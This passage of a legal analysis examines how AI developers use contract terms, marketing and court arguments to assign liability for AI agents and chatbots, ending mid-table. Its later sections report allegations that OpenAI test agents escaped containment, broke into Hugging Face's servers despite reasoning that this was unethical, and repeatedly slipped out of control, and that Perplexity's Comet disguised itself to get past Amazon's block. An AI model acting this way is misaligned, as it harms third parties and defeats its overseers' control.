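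Most of these contracts also affect whether outsiders learn about a dispute. OpenAI requires individual users in the United States to take most disputes to arbitration, a private alternative to court, unless they opt out within 30 days. SpaceXSI specifies the courts of two Texas counties, but if a judge refuses to enforce that choice, the dispute goes to arbitration that both sides must keep confidential. Both companies bar class actions. Arbitration usually allows less discovery than a lawsuit, so a company is less likely to have to disclose a memo in which engineers predicted the agent's behaviour. That makes it safer for the company to describe the behaviour as a surprise.

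### Business contracts and the indemnities companies offer

Business customers get better terms. In the May 2025 version of its standard business agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will work materially as the documentation describes, and it caps each side's liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. An August 2026 extract in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* also refers to a cap tied to 12 months. The enterprise version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) has a similar warranty and a similar cap. SpaceXSI's warranty excludes any failure that results from the system's output, so a customer could bring a claim over an outage, but probably not over a bad decision the agent made.

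The liability cap in both contracts disappears if the company was grossly negligent or engaged in wilful misconduct. If a customer pays $60,000 a year and loses $10 million when an agent wipes its records, the developer owes at most $60,000 for ordinary carelessness but could owe the full $10 million for gross negligence. Gross negligence generally means an extreme disregard of an obvious risk, so a developer facing such a claim would have a strong reason to say that nobody expected the agent's behaviour. Describing the system as an autonomous agent could be worth far more here than in a dispute with a consumer.

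The best-known protection that AI companies offer to business customers is an indemnity for intellectual property claims, mostly about copyright. Microsoft announced one for Copilot in September 2023, Google followed in October and Anthropic in December. Under OpenAI's current service terms, the company will cover a business customer whose use of an output infringes someone's copyright. It will not pay in several situations, among them:

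- The customer knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe.
- The customer switched off or ignored OpenAI's filters, citations or safety features.
- The customer changed the output or combined it with another company's product.
- The claim concerns a trademark that the customer used in trade.

OpenAI also offers no indemnity for features it labels beta or preview. More importantly, this kind of indemnity covers what the system writes, not what it does. The developer may pay if an agent copies a paragraph from a novel, but the indemnity doesn't apply if the agent emails a confidential file to a competitor. Companies had a commercial reason to introduce these indemnities, because copyright owners were already suing AI companies and buyers were nervous. They could offer similar cover for agents' actions if enough customers refused to buy without it. In June 2026, the American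 law firm FKKS noted that businesses can ask their suppliers to indemnify them for harm from "unauthorized autonomous conduct". Neither OpenAI's nor SpaceXSI's standard business terms contain such a promise.

Often the customer bears the liability instead. Under both companies' business terms, a customer that builds its own application on the model must indemnify the developer against third-party claims about that application. If the furniture shop sued the developer over its deleted records, a term like this would let the developer pass the cost on to the bookkeeping firm. The firm's only protection would then be its own contract with the shop.

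Loyal Agents, a project that compares AI companies' terms, points out that a company selling an agent built on someone else's model can accept limited duties to its customers that the model's developer has refused. Its contract would then match its advertising, but it would take on more responsibility than the developer. By contrast, SpaceXSI's enterprise terms include a routine clause under which neither party is the other's agent, so the supplier of the "agent" owes the customer none of the loyalty that agency law would impose.

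Powerful customers can get different terms. The United States government buys OpenAI's services under an amended agreement that its purchasing agency approved in April 2026. OpenAI gave up the customer's promise to indemnify it and the requirement to arbitrate, and the liability cap no longer applies to injury or death caused by negligence. Bargaining power may not fully explain these changes, because federal law generally forbids agencies to promise open-ended payments. Still, OpenAI's willingness to sell on these terms weakens any suggestion that it could not do business without the standard ones.

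### Systematic comparisons of AI terms

Academic work on these contracts is recent and the samples are small. Birhane (2026), of Trinity College Dublin, examined the terms of six generative AI services as they would apply to a consumer in the European Union. The study used a codebook, a fixed list of features to look for in each contract, which was published so that others can repeat the work. It confirmed known problems, such as services using customers' data for training by default, and raised new concerns about responsibility, liability and consumers' rights. It also repeats an older finding that people don't really understand the terms they accept. Six contracts can show that a practice exists among popular services but not how common it is across the industry, and reading contracts cannot show how judges would treat them.

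A second comparison, *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), looks at several chatbots and focuses more on enforcement. Its main example is the sexualised images that people made with Grok from late December 2025, at least 20,000 within weeks. The company had threatened to suspend users who broke its rules in this way, but the study found that little had happened. A rule against misuse helps a company present its system as a tool, because the company can say that the user broke the contract, even if it rarely enforces the rule and the system readily does what the rule forbids. A company that seriously enforced its rules would have a much stronger case for blaming the user.

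### The companies' defence of their terms

The companies can reasonably reply that software makers were disclaiming warranties and capping damages long before chatbots existed, and that free software normally comes "as is." A program can run in millions of settings that its maker never sees, and the maker can't insure a customer's entire business for a $20 subscription. Anthropic tells customers that it would not offer its services without the limits on liability, and SpaceXSI tells business customers that its prices reflect them. If the companies accepted more liability, they would probably charge more or offer less, and some users would prefer a cheaper service with the limits.

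The other part of the reply is that users control the agent. They decide whether to connect it to a bank account, which files it can open and whether it has to ask before it acts. A user who gives an agent full access to an inbox and goes on holiday has taken a risk that OpenAI could not have prevented without disabling the feature. It makes sense for the user to bear at least part of the loss from this kind of mistake, much as a court would reduce a careless claimant's damages.

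This defence works better for a chatbot than for an agent. A person can check a chatbot's answer before relying on it, and traditional software mostly does what its user tells it to. An agent's selling point is that the user doesn't have to watch it. Reviewing every step would use up much of the time saved, and a user whose agent works at night may not learn about a mistake until morning. Developers also keep a good deal of control, since they train the model, choose the default permissions and decide whether deleting a folder requires confirmation. Even if a contract gives all of the responsibility to the user, a court can still take that control into account.

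### Where contract terms stop working

A contract binds the people who agree to it. If an agent sends a defamatory email about a neighbour, the neighbour has never accepted the developer's terms and can sue without regard to the cap. An outside company harmed during a developer's own tests, such as the AI-hosting platform Hugging Face, is in much the same position, since it was not using the system. As FKKS notes, agreements between businesses and suppliers don't bind consumers or regulators either. The indemnities in the table are partly an attempt to deal with this. They can't stop the neighbour from suing, but they can make the user repay the developer. This protection is limited in practice because most individuals couldn't pay a large award.

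Contracts with minors are another difficulty. Anthropic requires consumers to be at least 18. OpenAI and SpaceXSI accept users from 13 with a parent's permission, and SpaceXSI's terms bind both parent and child. In most American states a minor can cancel a contract, and courts disagree about whether parents can give up a child's right to sue. A company may still use its terms as evidence that the user broke a rule, as OpenAI did in the Raine case, which concerns a teenager's suicide.

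Consumer law can cancel a term even for adults who clicked "accept". In the United States, a judge may refuse to enforce a grossly one-sided contract that the customer had no chance to negotiate. The commercial code that most states have adopted also presumes that a seller of consumer goods can't exclude damages for personal injury. This rule applies to an AI service only if software counts as goods, a question that is also unsettled in product liability.

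European rules are stricter. Under the EU's directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if it creates a significant imbalance against them and violates good faith. The directive lists terms that exclude liability for death or injury among its examples of terms that may be unfair. British law bans a trader from excluding liability to consumers for death or injury caused by negligence. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, does not let a manufacturer use a contract to avoid its liability to an injured person. The new directive also covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes.

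The companies have adapted their contracts accordingly. OpenAI has separate *Europe Terms of Use*, and Anthropic has separate terms for British consumers. SpaceXSI's European clauses differ greatly from its American ones. In the European clauses, it accepts responsibility to consumers for losses that result from its own breach of the terms or that were reasonably foreseeable when the customer signed up, and it acknowledges that the law gives consumers a guarantee covering the service. Because the software is the same in both regions, the user's sole responsibility for what it does partly reflects American contract law rather than how much control users have.

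### Tesla: the name, the manual and the jury

The carmaker Tesla has had this problem for longer than any chatbot company. It introduced a driver-assistance system called Autopilot in the mid-2010s and began selling an option called Full Self-Driving in 2016. Neither name matched the driver's legal position. Tesla's manuals and on-screen warnings told drivers to pay attention and be ready to take over at any moment, and the company has consistently held that the driver is responsible. Yet a 2016 promotional video opened with a statement that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that "the car is driving itself".

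In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and he admitted fault. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways, allowed drivers to use it elsewhere, and encouraged them to trust it too much. As evidence, they cited Tesla's advertising and public statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk.

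In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set compensatory damages at $129 million and assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, making Tesla's share about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla blamed the driver, called the verdict wrong and promised to appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

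Tesla's argument about the driver reduced the compensation it owed by about $86 million, but not the punitive damages, which were more than four times as large as the compensation that remained. McGee may have accepted every warning Tesla gave him, but the victims were bystanders who had agreed to nothing, so no term in his agreement with the company could limit their claims.

The Florida verdict doesn't establish a rule, since two California juries found for Tesla in 2023 in cases about crashes that involved Autopilot. Jurors in one of those cases said afterwards that the company had warned the driver clearly enough. The Florida case differs from the California cases in several ways, including the evidence about where drivers could switch the system on, so it is impossible to say how much of the $243 million was due to the advertising.

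The California case was about the names themselves. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses companies to make and sell cars there, accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla, whose manual described the system as a tool, answered that the department had known about the names for years without objecting, and that the First Amendment protected its right to advertise the system as self-driving.

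An administrative judge ruled against Tesla, and in December 2025 the department adopted the finding that the marketing was deceptive. The department held back a 30-day suspension of Tesla's sales licence to give the company time to comply. Tesla pointed out that no customer had complained in the case. By then it had added the word "Supervised" to the name Full Self-Driving, and in February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licence. Tesla nevertheless sued that month to have the finding set aside. It may want to remove a ruling that future plaintiffs could quote, or it may believe the ruling is wrong.

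An AI "colleague" that needs constant supervision resembles an "Autopilot" that needs an attentive driver. In both cases, the warning is in a document that fewer people read than the advertisement. But a car can kill a stranger within seconds of a lapse in attention, while most errors by office software only cost money. Outsiders have more difficulty recovering purely financial losses in court than damages for injury or death.

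### Enforcement against exaggerated claims of AI ability

Advertising seldom becomes part of the contract. OpenAI's terms make the written agreement the entire agreement, and SpaceXSI's expressly exclude statements by its employees and representatives. A customer who relied on the promise that an agent could "handle everything" will struggle to enforce it as a contractual term. Regulators can still act, because laws against deceptive advertising apply whatever the contract says. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, judges an advertisement by the overall impression it makes, and small print elsewhere is not usually enough to correct a misleading headline.

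In September 2024 the FTC announced several cases about AI claims, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. In April 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which claimed 98 per cent accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text. In testing, the tool was 53 per cent accurate on general writing. In August 2025 the agency sued Air AI over its promises about customers' earnings and refunds. Air AI had marketed its conversational software as a replacement for human sales staff.

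Financial regulators have acted more directly against claims of autonomy. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what American companies tell investors, found in January 2025 that Presto Automation had misled them about a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, but most orders needed a person's help. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases by itself. According to the indictment, workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand, and the rate of automation was effectively zero.

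In the Presto and Nate cases, officials alleged that the system was less autonomous than the company claimed. But if an agent does work alone and then does something harmful, its developer could truthfully say that the advertisement was accurate. The agencies also chose claims they could test, such as an accuracy rate or the share of orders completed without help. A claim such as "Built to handle everything" is probably too vague to disprove.

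## Court filings: what companies have argued and how courts have answered

A company sued over an AI system has to tell a judge what the system is and who is responsible for it. Court records are therefore the best place to check whether companies really blame the AI, but much of their content is unproven. A complaint consists of allegations, and when a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law would then give the plaintiff a remedy. A judge who lets the case continue has not found that the company did anything wrong. A preliminary injunction, which applies while a case is pending, reflects the judge's view of who will probably win. A settlement usually leaves the legal questions undecided.

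### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement discounts. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. This was wrong. The airline did not grant the discount after travel, as a page linked from the answer explained. Air Canada refused to pay the difference, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that handles small claims.

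Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, paraphrased this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

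Air Canada's argument was weak because a company normally answers for what its employees tell customers, so comparing the chatbot to a human representative should have made the airline liable. The comparison could help Air Canada only if the chatbot was independent of it, and Moffatt would then have had a claim against software with no money. Winning would have saved Air Canada a few hundred dollars, or far more if the same rule had covered all its chatbot's conversations. But a company may give little thought to its arguments in such a small dispute, so the case is poor evidence of a deliberate strategy.

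### Garcia v. Character Technologies: speech and product claims

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that the app was defective and that the company had failed to warn users about its dangers.

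Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. It relied on its users' right to receive speech, which American law protects separately from a speaker's right to speak. A company making this argument can claim protection for a chatbot's words without accepting that it wrote them. If the argument had succeeded, most of the case would have ended before Garcia's lawyers could demand internal documents.

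In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled that the company could invoke its users' rights, but said she was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify.

Conway also allowed the product-liability claims to continue, although the company argued that it offered a service. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of a proper age check, but not for complaints about ideas or expression in the conversations. This distinction gives later plaintiffs a reason to present a harmful conversation as the result of a design fault.

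In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and families in several other states, and did not publish the terms. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

### False statements: a disclaimer in Georgia and a search engine in Germany

OpenAI defeated a defamation claim in Georgia partly by presenting ChatGPT as a fallible tool whose users had been warned about errors. Fred Riehl, who edited a website about guns, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. Its summary included a made-up accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 a state judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given the company's disclaimers and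 the warnings ChatGPT had displayed. She also ruled against Walters because he had not shown negligence or any damages.

Schneier described this defence as the argument that no sensible person would have relied on the output. It worked partly because Riehl knew how ChatGPT behaved, soon realised that the accusation was false and never published it. The defence would be weaker against someone who lost a customer because a reader believed the output.

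A German court held in 2026 that the AI summaries Google displays with its search results are Google's own statements. Under German law, a search engine normally has to act against unlawful material in its results only after someone reports a clear violation. If the court had treated the summaries as other people's content, that rule would have protected Google, and a person defamed by a summary might have had to find and report the error before Google had to act. A court in Hamburg had already issued a preliminary order against xAI in September 2025 over a false claim by its chatbot Grok about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. Neither court needed to decide whether the software was an agent, because in each case the company had published the words.

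### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated California cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. The *First Amended Complaint* filed by his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, brings strict product liability and negligence claims against OpenAI, both for defective design and for failure to warn under each theory. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their allegation that ChatGPT had become Adam's "confidant and therapist". They also allege that OpenAI could have detected and stopped the conversations, because it already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

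OpenAI denied liability in November 2025 and made several arguments, none of which blamed ChatGPT:

- **Misuse.** OpenAI attributed the death, so far as it could be said to have a cause, at least partly to Adam's improper and unforeseeable use of ChatGPT. This could reduce the damages or defeat the claim.
- **Causation.** OpenAI argued that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If a jury agreed that ChatGPT made no difference, both the negligence and the product claims would fail.
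- **Breach of terms.** OpenAI pointed out that its terms required minors to have a parent's permission, banned use for self-harm and told users not to rely on the output.
- **Immunity.** OpenAI also invoked Section 230.

The misuse argument is in some tension with the argument about terms. California law generally treats misuse as a complete defence to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company that bans the use of its chatbot for self-harm has evidently considered that someone might use it that way. OpenAI can reply that it foresaw the risk and took reasonable precautions, but this answers the negligence claim better than the strict liability claim. Its evidence about Adam's earlier history may also be accurate, even though the company benefits from presenting it.

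*When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (McGuireWoods, 2025) describes a similar case, in which the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to the GPT-4o model. California has put many such lawsuits from different state courts before one judge, in Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco on 14 October 2026 and expected them to join the proceeding. Coordination saves time and makes inconsistent rulings less likely, but it does not decide the merits of the claims.

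Law professor Robin Feldman, quoted in the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, thinks the central question in these lawsuits is whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers. Someone who misuses a library book usually can't blame the librarian, but an adviser who encourages a vulnerable client may well share the blame. OpenAI's misuse defence fits the library comparison, and the Raines' word "therapist" fits the adviser comparison. Feldman expects a court to weigh the alleged defect against what fixing it would do to the product.

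### Mass shootings and the duty to warn

OpenAI has also defended lawsuits by people who never agreed to its terms. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims, their relatives and the province sued OpenAI over her use of ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarises the company's motion of 7 December, in which OpenAI denied having any duty to alert the police. American courts sometimes require psychotherapists to protect an identifiable person whom a patient threatens, but OpenAI argued that it had no such special duty.

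This argument could end the negligence claims without an inquiry into how ChatGPT behaved, but OpenAI also defended the chatbot's behaviour. It accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures support OpenAI's claim that its safeguards worked. The plaintiffs may answer that 1,800 refusals gave the company plenty of warning, although an automatic refusal does not mean that any employee read the conversation. Days before the motion, a judge had refused to keep all of the shooter's conversations sealed, so outsiders may be able to check both sides' accounts.

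OpenAI took a similar position in a federal lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argued that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Because this argument rests on the unpredictability of a person, OpenAI can claim that the harm was unforeseeable without admitting that it failed to foresee its own system's behavior.

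### State governments sue over safety claims

Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 under common law and the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. In late September, the state asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing what it called a "reckless, unacceptably risky product" without safeguards approved by outsiders (Slashdot, *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development*, 2026). Florida also wants the court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance, while OpenAI has tried to keep the case away from a state jury (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*).

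Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their complaints share long identical passages and the same outside lawyers, so they amount to one set of arguments before eight courts. The main allegation, Bernard and Hendrix explain, is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about its products, particularly to parents. The states also cite the company's admissions about agents that acted without permission, and Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Texas sued the same month under its consumer-protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

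Arguments about what caused an output are of little help against a deception claim. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and knew otherwise, the statement was misleading whether a later conversation went wrong because of a defect, a user's trick or the model's own tendencies. OpenAI would do better to show that its claims were accurate, too general to mislead or properly qualified. Describing the system as unpredictable could help the states by suggesting that the company had no basis for its assurances. These are still allegations, and the number of states making them is not evidence that they are true.

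### The "political question" argument in Hawaii

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI-safety advocate in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in May 2025, though he had not suffered a specific injury. He asked a federal court to bar OpenAI's products from the state until the company showed that it had comprehensive safety measures. Hunt alleged defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance, and cited warnings by AI companies' own leaders about the dangers of advanced AI.

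OpenAI sought to dismiss Hunt's Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments with an argument that did not depend on what an AI system is. It invoked the political question doctrine, under which federal courts leave certain disputes to the elected branches of government. MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) quotes the company as calling Hunt's grievances "policy issues that the Court cannot resolve" without balancing competing interests across society. OpenAI maintained this position in August, when Hunt argued that states could regulate AI because the US Senate had removed a proposed ten-year ban on such laws, according to MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). If courts widely accepted the argument, companies could avoid lawsuits that seek to stop AI development before anyone is hurt, but it would help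 them much less against people seeking compensation for harm they had already suffered.

In the same motion, OpenAI referred to harm from "the use of a lawful product" to argue that public nuisance law did not apply. It also opposed Hunt's product-liability claims. These positions are logically consistent, since a lawful product can be free of defects and Hunt had no injury to sue over. But a plaintiff in a later case could quote OpenAI's use of the word "product".

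In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint in September because Hunt lacked standing, the right to bring a case. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete, personal injury that the defendant's conduct caused and the court could remedy. Hunt alleged only that AI might disrupt jobs, tourism and culture in Hawaii, which would affect everyone there. Otake also noted that banning OpenAI alone would leave competitors free to offer comparable systems. She allowed him to amend most of his claims.

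OpenAI won, but Otake expressly declined to decide its political question argument. She quoted a California judge who had dismissed an earlier suit about AI's dangers and reminded the plaintiffs that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

### Workday: when the vendor is the agent

Companies have more reason to discuss agency when software makes decisions or takes actions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in California in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

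Workday replied that it only supplied software, and that employers chose the criteria and made the decisions. This is a tool framing in which the user is a business customer. It could have protected Workday completely, because the federal discrimination laws in the case apply to employers, employment agencies and their agents, not to every firm that sells equipment to employers. If that argument had succeeded, Mobley would have had to sue more than 100 employers separately, probably without knowing which had used the screening features.

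In Mobley v. Workday, Judge Rita Lin ruled in July 2024 that Workday could count as the employers' agent, because Mobley alleged that employers had given it their traditional task of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. She reasoned that treating software decision-makers differently from human ones could gut anti-discrimination law. It helped Mobley that Workday's website advertised that its software could sort candidates automatically.

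The agent in Lin's ruling is Workday, a company that can pay damages, and the software is the tool it allegedly used to do the employers' work. Agency law therefore added a second company that might be liable. In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age-discrimination claim. Lin did not find in either ruling that Workday's tools discriminate.

### Amazon v. Perplexity: whose permission counts?

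Perplexity makes an AI browser called Comet, which can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and California's equivalent law. It alleged that Comet had disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that Perplexity had evaded a technical barrier and ignored demands to stop. Amazon claimed losses that included the cost of detecting and blocking the software.

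Perplexity described its Comet assistant as the user's own agent, with the same permissions as the user. It argued that if customers may shop on Amazon, software acting on their instructions may too. This argument presents Comet as a tool while also relying on the legal meaning of agency, and it would have been a complete defence if the user's consent was enough to authorise access. The description has some merit, because users choose what Comet buys and may reasonably want help with shopping.

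In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity, through its Comet software, had entered users' Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She drew on an earlier case in which Facebook users had let another company into their accounts after Facebook told it to stay out. In her preliminary view, the access was Perplexity's because it built and ran the software, even though users had given the instructions. The federal appeals court temporarily paused the injunction the same month.

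### LASST v. OpenAI: can a company "knowingly" do what its agents did?

In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face's servers without instructions from any user. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the breach. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report that the suit appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its own rogue systems.

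Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes LASST's allegation that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused the access, which would violate section 502 of California's Penal Code. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant". Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can sue under section 502, so LASST relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop a business practice that breaks another law. That statute doesn't provide for damages, and LASST asks for an order that would stop OpenAI from knowingly entering other people's systems, directly or through its agents.

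OpenAI's most obvious defense would be that the agents did the hacking. To block that defense, LASST cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which since January 2026 has barred a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". LASST sums up its position by saying that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", which resembles the rule that employers are responsible for what their employees do at work.

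Section 1714.46 removes a defence, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The company could accept responsibility for its agents and still argue that nobody there knew they would enter Hugging Face's systems. LASST replies that OpenAI ran the tests without the filters meant to block dangerous cyber activity, found that agents had compromised an internal tool, took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok. If true, this would be good evidence of carelessness but weaker evidence that OpenAI knew about the particular intrusion, unless a court treats ignoring an obvious risk as a form of knowledge.

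A court could also ask whether the agents' own reasoning counts as the company's knowledge. LASST cites an independent report in which some agents recognised that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". The law commonly attributes an employee's knowledge to the employer, but it has no settled rule for a model's written reasoning. If a judge extended the employment rule to software, describing the agents as knowing actors would supply the missing element of the claim against OpenAI. The same difficulty arises under federal law, since the CFAA generally requires intentional access. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's note to clients, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked in August whether a company could be liable under the CFAA when the "actor" is an autonomous agent.

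LASST's most immediate problem is showing that it was injured. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, but the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST. LASST alleges that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil-society groups and the public about the breach. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a medical association whose staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy, provided that the time was separate from the lawsuit. OpenAI could argue that explaining AI incidents is normal work for a group like LASST. Section 1714.46 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI might dispute whether the section covers harm to Hugging Face in a case that LASST brought.

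Hugging Face would not have the same difficulty with standing. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said his group went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not acting. State court suits LASST better than federal court would. In 2024 the US Supreme Court refused to let doctors' groups establish standing by spending money to oppose a regulator's decision, and Otake relied on that ruling when she dismissed Hunt's case.

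An OpenAI spokesperson called the breach "a serious incident" but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". The spokesperson was speaking to the press and did not specify a legal defence or claim that the AI was responsible. OpenAI has better arguments than blaming the AI, since section 1714.46 is in force and LASST's injury is open to dispute.

### The November lawsuits: foreseeability and executives' warnings

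California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the same breach on 16 November 2026. The state doesn't need to show that it lost money or property, which avoids the main weakness in LASST's case. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance. It dismisses "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

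The attorney general also alleges that the models behave unpredictably and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These allegations are consistent with the claim that the harm was foreseeable because, as with the Law Commission's cleaning robot, only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. Here, that means foreseeing that agents with hacking skills and a weak barrier might break into something. If the figure of 80 is accurate and the earlier incidents resembled this one, OpenAI would have difficulty calling the breach a surprise.

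*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's public response, in which a spokesperson referred to the company's efforts to address "misaligned model activity", meaning that a model pursues aims or uses methods its developer did not intend. The spokesperson added that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. This complaint about selective enforcement may be fair, and it could help OpenAI argue that its precautions matched the industry's. But it also suggests that the whole industry knew about the risk, which supports the state's argument that the harm was foreseeable.

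Four days earlier, four nonprofits had asked a San Francisco court to freeze the development of the most advanced models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund et al., 2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying there is about a 25 per cent chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". It also quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

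Companies have good reasons to publish such warnings, since securities law requires them to disclose serious risks to investors and safety research depends on openness. A warning about a general danger is also weaker evidence than an internal report that a particular test is unsafe. The complaint includes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Hunt had quoted a version of it in *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* in Scientific American, conceding that Altman was probably joking. The nonprofits will also have to show their own injury. No defendant had responded in court by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

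### How often companies have blamed the AI

The company's legal arguments are clear in nine of the disputes above, counting the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits as one. Only Air Canada came close to arguing that the AI was responsible for the harm. In four cases, companies relied on speech or platform immunity, on users' misuse or unreasonable reliance, or on a lack of causation. The table lists a case more than once if the company made several arguments.

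| Argument | Cases | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was responsible | Moffatt | Rejected |
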